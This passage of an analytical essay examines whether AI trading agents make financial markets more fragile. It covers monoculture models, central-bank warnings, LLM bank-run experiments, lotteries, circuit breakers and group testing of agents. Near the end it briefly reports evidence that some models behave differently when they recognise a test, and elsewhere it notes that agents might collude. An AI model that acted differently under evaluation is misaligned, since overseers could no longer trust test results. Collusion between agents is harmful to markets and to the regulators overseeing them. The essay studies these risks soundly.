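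λ′ has a more fundamental problem. In the standard theory that Meng and Chen use, and in their own list of parameters, a lower λ means a deeper market, where an order of a given size moves the price less. In their model λ falls as more institutions adopt AI, so by their definition the market becomes better at absorbing trades. Yet they describe this as a loss of depth that makes the market more fragile. Their claim that risk accelerates as AI spreads depends on this step, so it is doubtful.

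The other estimates are also uncertain. Meng and Chen estimate β from how long prices stay away from a measure of fundamentals, but they acknowledge that prices can also adjust slowly because investors are learning. They estimate ρ from the finding that returns differ less among institutions that appear to use AI than among others. They identify AI use largely from language in company filings, but a firm may mention AI without using it.

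Meng and Chen's most direct evidence comes from the holdings of large American investment managers. On a scale where 1 means identical portfolios, average similarity rose slightly, from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the following six years, and reached 0.131 in mid-2020. Portfolios could also have converged because a few technology companies grew so large that nearly everyone held more of them. Meng and Chen run several tests against such explanations and call the causal evidence suggestive. The data end in 2022, so they don't cover today's language-model agents.

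Some of the paper's other figures come from the model, though they look like market data. One example is the rise in the correlation between assets during crashes, from 0.72 in 2010 to 0.88 in 2024. Meng and Chen simulated these figures because they had no access to detailed trading records, so the figures can't confirm the theory.

They also model dependence on AI. People who rely on a system get less practice, so their own judgment deteriorates and the system looks better by comparison. In the model, the error variance of human judgment grows by a factor of 1 + κd each period, where d is the weight on AI advice and κ is now the rate at which skill decays. Institutions then find it harder to give up AI than to adopt it. In the simulation, the shift towards AI took about eight years and the return took more than 15.

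This effect follows from the assumption that unused skills decay. Research on pilots who rely on autopilot supports the assumption in general, but Meng and Chen don't measure skill decay in fund managers. Their simulation also started with 10% of institutions using AI and reached about 40%, well short of a complete monoculture. The mechanism still deserves attention because people had to decide in the flash crash whether to restart their firms' programs, and people who had lost the ability to judge a market for themselves would be less useful in that role.

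### What has to be similar

Agents share a model if the same program does their reasoning. They share information if they see the same data, an objective if they pursue the same goal, and a trigger if the same event makes them act. Agents can share some of these without the others, but people who argue from similar models tend to treat them as one thing.

The R1 investors disagreed even though they shared a model, information and an objective. The traders whose positions crypto exchanges liquidated in October 2025 may have used completely different methods and held different opinions, but they had all borrowed under similar rules, and that was enough for the exchanges to sell their holdings at the same time. A shared trigger can therefore produce correlated actions even when agents' beliefs differ. Shared information has a similar effect when agents respond to it in the same way, as the two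 vans do when they follow one traffic forecast.

Differences in agents' objectives may matter most for finding buyers when prices fall. After a sharp fall, an agent that has to limit this month's losses will sell, while one saving for a client's retirement in 30 years may buy, even if both run on the same model and expect the same thing to happen next week. But if their owners give both the same loss limit, the second agent will sell too.

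Mixing models isn't a reliable safeguard, since some of the uniform markets that Saxena and colleagues tested were calmer than the mixed one. But uniform markets aren't necessarily safe either, because they depend on a single model, and the misinformation results show what happens if that model fails.

Kohli's simulations suggest that counting models is also a poor way to measure the danger. Across 240 simulated economies with widely varying settings, provider concentration did not predict how severe later falls would be, and the correlation between agents' views explained 12% of the variation in severity. An index that combined the size of the agents' total trading swings with market volatility and price impact explained 56%. The economies all share Kohli's assumptions, so the result needs testing on real trades, but it makes sense that agents' combined behavior would predict the severity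 of falls better than which company built them.

### The case that AI could steady markets

More accurate information should prevent some runs on sound institutions, as with the investors who stay at a resilience of 0.45. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to absorb small shocks and reduce everyday volatility, and cite evidence that conventional algorithmic trading usually makes it easier to buy and sell. Meng and Chen also accept that AI can improve prices and lower costs when adoption is moderate and systems differ.

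People caused bank runs and bubbles long before they had AI, and most of the language models that Saxena and colleagues tested overpriced the asset less than people did. Anyone arguing that AI increases systemic risk has to compare it with human traders under the same conditions, not with an ideal market.

The question will be hard to settle by watching markets. Danielsson and Uthemann predict that AI will make ordinary days calmer and rare crises worse, and Meng and Chen predict much the same for a monoculture. A few quiet years would therefore fit both their warnings and the view that AI makes markets safer. Evidence from the first fast sell-off involving many AI agents would be more useful, especially if researchers could see which agents sold and why.

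### Official warnings

Financial authorities mostly describe systemic risk from AI trading as something that could develop. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said that agents could amplify volatility under stress if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers", especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. The evidence supports this warning about similar responses better than it would support one about shared models. Her most immediate concern for financial stability, however, was AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks.

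The Bank of England has nevertheless become more concerned about trading. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, explored two ways firms' use of AI models could threaten stability. In October 2025 Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI at that point, though herding was a possible one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Collusion is a separate danger from the one in the argument about similar models.

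In its financial stability assessment later that month, the committee considered what might happen when many agents respond to similar information, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported. The committee also considered agents that interact across institutions.

The Bank's approach to regulation may be changing too. For years it had maintained that existing rules were sufficient, but Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described Breeden's speech as a potential shift. Breeden said that present frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". A few months earlier, Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. The Bank was already running simulations of herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England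 Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, among others, to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

Kohli lists 2024 reports by the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, among those that identify herding and concentration as possible threats. In June 2026 the Board began consulting on sound practices for adopting AI. These institutions take the risk seriously, but their agreement isn't independent evidence of its size. They have no record of a crisis caused by AI agents to study, so they rely on much the same theory, simulations and older market episodes as everyone else.

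## Remedies and the failures they fit

Each way that expectations go wrong calls for a different remedy. Drivers who disagree about which way to pull over for an ambulance need a rule they all follow. Investors on the verge of a run need assurance that enough others will stay. When everyone heads for the same road or server, agents need a way to act differently from one another. Capped school recommendations gave families in New York a way to do this.

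A remedy applied to the wrong failure can do harm. If the two delivery vans each chose a road by an independent coin toss, they would take different roads half the time. But if cars used the same method to choose which side to pull over to for an ambulance, half of all pairs would end up on opposite sides of the street. Broadcasting that the main road is clear gives both vans the same expectation, so they both take that road and each needs 40 minutes.

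Some remedies work whatever the agents expect. Spending limits in the Beer Game blocked the largest orders regardless of the reasoning behind them, and varied selling rules halved the bad falls in Kohli's simulation. Other remedies change expectations indirectly. Private signals, for example, led the language-model investors to reason from the same kind of cutoff.

### When public information does harm

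Morris and Shin (2002) showed in *Social Value of Public Information* that giving everyone better information can make outcomes worse, even when every agent uses it sensibly.

In their model, each agent picks a number and wants it to be close to both the true value θ and the numbers that others pick. The weight on matching others is r, between 0 and 1. Matching only moves points from one agent to another, so the group as a whole does best when everyone is close to θ. Each agent has a private estimate x, and all of them see a public estimate y. A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error, and the public and private precisions are α and β. In equilibrium each agent picks

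[αy + β(1 − r)x] / [α + β(1 − r)].

An agent that cared only about accuracy would use the same formula with r = 0. The agents here discount their private estimates because only the public one helps them guess what others will pick. Their average squared error is

[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]².

The table applies this to r = 0.75, with a private precision of 1.

| Precision of the public signal | Most accurate weight on it | Weight that agents give it | Average squared error |
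|---|---|---|---|
| No public signal | – | – | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 80% | 94% | 0.22 |

A poor public signal makes the group less accurate than it would be with no signal. This harm doesn't depend on a run, since the model has only one equilibrium. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, likewise find that complementarity makes agents more sensitive to public information and makes aggregate outcomes more volatile.

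The conditions for harm are fairly narrow, though. Making a public signal slightly more precise is harmful only if α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is never more than 1/8. Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply with the same main title, argued that the model favors transparency. But the threshold is higher for an authority deciding whether to publish anything. By the same formulas, a signal is worse than silence until α/β reaches 2r − 1, which is 1/2 in the table.

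AI agents that read the same data feed have a public signal, even if no authority announced it. If they have no other information, a more accurate feed always helps. The danger is greatest when agents neglect good information of their own in favor of a mediocre shared feed.

With substitutes, Morris and Shin find the opposite bias, in which agents lean on their private information because it sets them apart from the others. That should reduce crowding, but agents can overcorrect. In the two-road experiment, after a warning about followers, GPT-5.4 mini avoided the recommended road so consistently that it jammed the other one.

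### Commitments as assurance

Diamond and Dybvig's remedy for bank runs was deposit insurance. If depositors are sure to get their money, they have no reason to run, and the insurer rarely has to pay. Investors can also reassure each other by giving up the right to redeem. In the 50-investor fund at θ = 0.6, it would be enough for 10 of the 30 active investors to do this. Each of the other 20 would then face at most 19 redemptions, and staying would pay at least 1.02. All of them should therefore stay, and everyone would get 1.20.

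Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested whether language models can reach such agreements. Their framework, FRAIL, contains three situations:

- **A bank run.** Fifteen depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. Withdrawing pays 1.00 per unit and waiting until the end pays 1.114. The bank fails once depositors have taken out more than 8.48 of its 15 units. If deposits are equal, the ninth withdrawal breaks it, and the six depositors who stayed get about 0.82 each.
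- **Debt rollover.** Eight creditors have lent money to one borrower, and their loans come due in pairs in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. A creditor can then demand repayment or extend the loan for a round. The borrower's first assets mature in round 4, and selling any of them early brings in only 70% of their value.
- **Crowdfunding.** Fifteen backers can each pledge one unit to a project that needs 14. Pledged money earns no interest, so backers prefer to wait until others have pledged, but they get a refund if the project doesn't launch.

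Fu and colleagues ran seven models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, and one each from the Chinese developers Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax. In the baseline, agents saw the previous round's totals and couldn't communicate. The bank failed in 77% of episodes, the borrower defaulted in 83%, and 23% of crowdfunding projects didn't launch.

Three other versions let agents make commitments, which the simulation enforced. In the first, the bank, borrower or founder could offer to pay agents for a binding promise to stay, with payment due only if the institution succeeded. In the second, the same central player asked for promises without paying, and signers could leave after one round's notice. In the third, participants formed their own coalition, whose members could see who had joined and how much they had committed. Depositors needed three rounds to leave their coalition and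 could not return.

The table shows how many episodes succeeded out of 35, with five for each model.

| | No commitments | Paid by the central player | Requested by the central player, unpaid | Coalition of participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank survives | 8 | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| Borrower repays everyone | 6 | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| Project launches | 27 | 34 | 30 | 30 |

All three kinds of commitment helped on average, but their effects varied widely between models. Coalitions saved the bank in only 1 of 10 episodes with the two GPT models and in all 25 with the other five models. With DeepSeek, the bank survived every baseline episode, but creditors brought down the borrower every time unless they could form a coalition.

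Fu and colleagues conclude that early commitment matters more than payment. In the bank runs, agents committed an average of 8.9 units in response to paid offers, compared with 10.2 for unpaid requests and 11.9 for coalitions. Each promised bonus also adds to what the bank owes and brings it closer to insolvency. Unpaid agreements also got crowdfunding projects started sooner. Coalitions launched them in round 1.3 on average, compared with round 3.3 for paid backers.

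Payment mattered for Claude Sonnet 5. Its backers launched the project in all five episodes where the founder could pay them, and in none of the other 15. But the three arrangements also differ in how members leave and how soon they learn about each other, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. A cleaner test would add a bonus to the coalition and change nothing else.

The timing of commitments was more clearly linked to success. When agents committed more than 45% of the funds in the first three rounds, 82% of episodes succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. The lower group includes every baseline episode, in which agents could not make commitments. Among bank runs where they could, the success rate still rose from 58% at the lowest levels of early commitment to 91% at the highest.

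Part of this is arithmetic, because while depositors in the bank run keep 45% of deposits (6.75 units) locked in, the rest can withdraw at most 8.25 units, too little to break a bank that hasn't promised any bonuses. Depositors who had not committed provide better evidence that commitments build confidence. Their stated probability of withdrawing stayed near 20% when others could form a coalition, but rose towards 53% in the baseline. One Claude depositor put its probability of withdrawing at 5% after learning that others had committed 5.604 units and nobody had withdrawn.

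### How much FRAIL's design contributes

Fu and colleagues chose parameters that make failure possible but avoidable, so the failure rates don't estimate how often real banks would fail. The debt game leaves especially little room for error. By its published figures, the borrower can repay only one of the eight creditors before round 4, and a second early repayment makes it insolvent. Of the 29 baseline defaults, 26 happened before round 4.

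The bank run is less sensitive to this choice. Fu and colleagues also tested four of the models on a version with more cash and higher returns. By the same solvency test, that bank could lose more than 11 of its 15 units and remain solvent, but it failed in 17 of 20 baseline episodes.

A bigger problem is that agents only stated a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation drew their action at random from it. An agent that puts the probability at 5% would probably stay every time if it had to choose. In FRAIL, a withdrawal is final, so a steady 5% per round would by itself remove about 7 of the 15 depositors over 12 rounds. With equal deposits, the bank would fail about one time in five at 5% per round, and nine times out of ten at 10%.

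Random draws may have started many of the runs, because agents saw how much others had withdrawn in the previous round and their prompt described heavy withdrawals as a possible sign of elevated risk. The draws don't explain the whole result, though, since agents' stated probabilities rose far above 10%. Having agents choose directly would help separate real fear from small doubts that the simulation turned into withdrawals. Fu and colleagues suggest this check but haven't run it.

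All agents in an episode also used the same model, so the results don't show how DeepSeek's calm depositors would behave alongside GPT's nervous ones. With only five episodes per model, chance could also have a large effect on the results. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra's coalitions saved none of five banks in the standard version but three of five in a version with worse finances.

Outside a simulation, someone has to enforce the commitments, because a promise that an agent can break at any moment gives others little assurance. A fund can enforce them with notice periods or lock-up terms. But commitments can also trap investors in an institution that should fail. If θ were 0.45 in the mutual fund, staying would pay at most 0.90, and investors who had promised to stay would lose money even if nobody redeemed.

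### A lottery for sixty places

El Farol's customers need a way to agree on who goes, not assurance that others will come. A weekly lottery can settle this by selecting 60 of the 100 people to go, while the other 40 stay home.

Nobody gains by disobeying, because someone told to go finds 59 others at the bar and gets a payoff of 1, while someone told to stay home would be the 61st person there and get −1 instead of 0. Each person gets 0.60 a week on average, compared with 0 when everyone decides independently in equilibrium and 0.48 when everyone goes with the same probability, chosen to maximize the average payoff.

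This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, which the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a whole set of actions at random and tells each agent only its own part. The arrangement is an equilibrium if each agent does best by following its instruction when the others follow theirs. If p is the probability of each draw, u is the agent's payoff and s stands for the others' actions, then for every instruction a and every alternative b,

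Σ p(a, s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0, summed over s.

The two vans could likewise use a single coin toss to decide which one takes the main road and which the side road. Their trips would then average 25 minutes instead of 30.

A platform that takes bookings could run such a lottery, since it sees all the requests. Competing firms could run one without an operator by agreeing on a list of agents and ranking them with a random number published after the list closes. Each agent could then work out whether it was in the top 60. The list would need one entry per customer rather than per program, or a firm could register ten copies of its agent to get ten tickets.

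Ranking the agents also determines exactly how many go. In the server tests, each agent got a separately drawn number. Ranking them instead would have sent exactly six of the nine to the larger server every time.

The lottery is fragile when it has to fill the bar exactly. If each of the 40 losers had a 1% chance of going anyway, at least one would turn up in about a third of weeks and spoil the evening for everyone. Selecting only 55 people would leave a safety margin, but someone would have to check tickets at the door, because each of the 45 losers would know there was room for one more.

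Agents also have to expect each other to obey the lottery, because an agent that thinks others will ignore it has no reason to follow it. The lottery therefore corrects a self-defeating expectation by relying on a self-fulfilling one. The same kind of device can do damage where agents want to match each other. A random number like the one that sorts vans between roads could become a sunspot in a fund, setting off a run if investors came to treat it as a cue to redeem.

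### Trading halts and the magnet effect

A halt in trading gives buyers time to return, as the five-second pause may have done in the flash crash. In the United States, market-wide circuit breakers stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

Breeden has asked whether markets with AI agents need circuit breakers or "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown. Breeden raised this as a question for simulations to explore, not as a proposal.

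Halts can also cause the selling they are meant to stop, which economists call the magnet effect. Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being unable to sell during it, and so push prices down to the level that triggers the halt.

In January 2016, China's stock markets introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both limits on 4 January, its first day in force. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that prices took only seven minutes after the halt to fall to the second limit. DW reported that this took one minute on 7 January. That day's session lasted less than half an hour, and the regulator suspended the system the same day.

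The regulator blamed a magnet effect for speeding up the declines, as Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* reported, but denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the limits were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a trader who feared being locked in for the rest of the day had to sell before the market fell just two more percentage points. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed price discovery and added to volatility. But prices had been falling before the breaker existed, and two days of halts can't show how far prices would have fallen without it.

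The model in Chen and colleagues explains why even well-informed traders would sell early. It has two groups of investors, one more optimistic about the future dividend. Suppose the optimists think a share is worth 100 and own nine tenths of the wealth, while the pessimists think it is worth 90. Normally the price is about 99. But optimists who have borrowed to buy shares might go bankrupt during a halt because they can't sell while the market is closed. They therefore have to pay off their loans beforehand, and the pessimists will pay only 90 for their shares. Optimists foresee this and start selling sooner, so the price drops and becomes more volatile as the halt approaches. The effect is larger when there are few pessimists, because the normal price is then further above what the pessimists would pay.

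No trader in this model misjudges how the others will trade, so the magnet effect can arise without a coordination failure. The model also leaves out the coordination failures that a halt might interrupt, so it measures the costs of halts better than their benefits. The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), finds that a halt can make investors better or worse off overall.

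Evidence from American markets fits the model. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes the team's analysis of E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As prices approached a circuit breaker, volatility and trading volume rose and further sharp falls became more likely. However, a market close to its limit has already fallen a long way that day, and large falls increase volatility even without a circuit breaker.

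Vereckey reports that Chen advises setting wider limits in markets where prices normally move more, and looking for signs of disorder rather than relying on prices alone. American circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, though Chen saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests triggering halts by volatility instead of price, which weakens the magnet effect in its model. The five-second pause of 2010 carried less risk of a magnet effect, because a trader who missed the chance to sell had to wait only a few seconds for another.

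A kill switch that stopped only AI agents could have a stronger magnet effect than an ordinary halt, because an AI-run fund that expected to be frozen while everyone else kept trading would have more reason to sell beforehand. The exchange would also need to know which accounts AI agents control. If some of those agents were buying, switching them off would remove buyers just when the market was short of them. A halt of any kind does little for a fund whose lenders want their money back, because the fund will still have to sell when trading resumes.

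### Testing agents in groups

Firms can't choose a remedy without knowing how their agents fail together, and they can't learn that by testing each agent alone. The copies of R1 in the mutual fund experiment would all have passed a test on the break-even point at θ = 0.6, yet they made different choices.

Tests of single agents are still useful for measuring how an agent responds to a given expectation. A tester can tell an agent how many others are expected to redeem, vary that number and record the number at which its decision changes. A group test shows which expectations the agents form and what outcome their responses produce. Testers can also run the group test with and without a commitment scheme, a lottery or a halt, to check that the remedy doesn't make things worse.

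Groups need more than one kind of test, since DeepSeek had a perfect record in the bank run but failed completely in the debt game. They also need more than a few runs. If a group survives all five of its episodes, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 43%, according to Fu and colleagues' 95% intervals. A tester would need about 300 runs without a failure to be similarly confident that the rate is below 1%.

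Testing groups that mix different models takes more work, because there are 54,264 ways to divide 15 places among seven models and testers can try only a sample. It makes sense to start with the mixtures that customers use, then replace one agent at a time to see which ones affect the outcome.

The Bank of England's herding simulations could become a setting for such tests. They are part of BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), in which LLM agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. The plan in the project's report also includes a comparison with agents that follow simple rules, which would help establish whether language models herd more than the programs they might replace, or whether any trader in the same position would sell.

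Results from a simulated market can be misleading if agents recognize it as a test. Breeden cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in realistic situations. Firms also usually can't obtain their competitors' agents, though they can test their own agents against copies of themselves. An exchange or a regulator could ask all the firms to submit their agents to a shared simulation, and to resubmit them whenever they change the model or its instructions.
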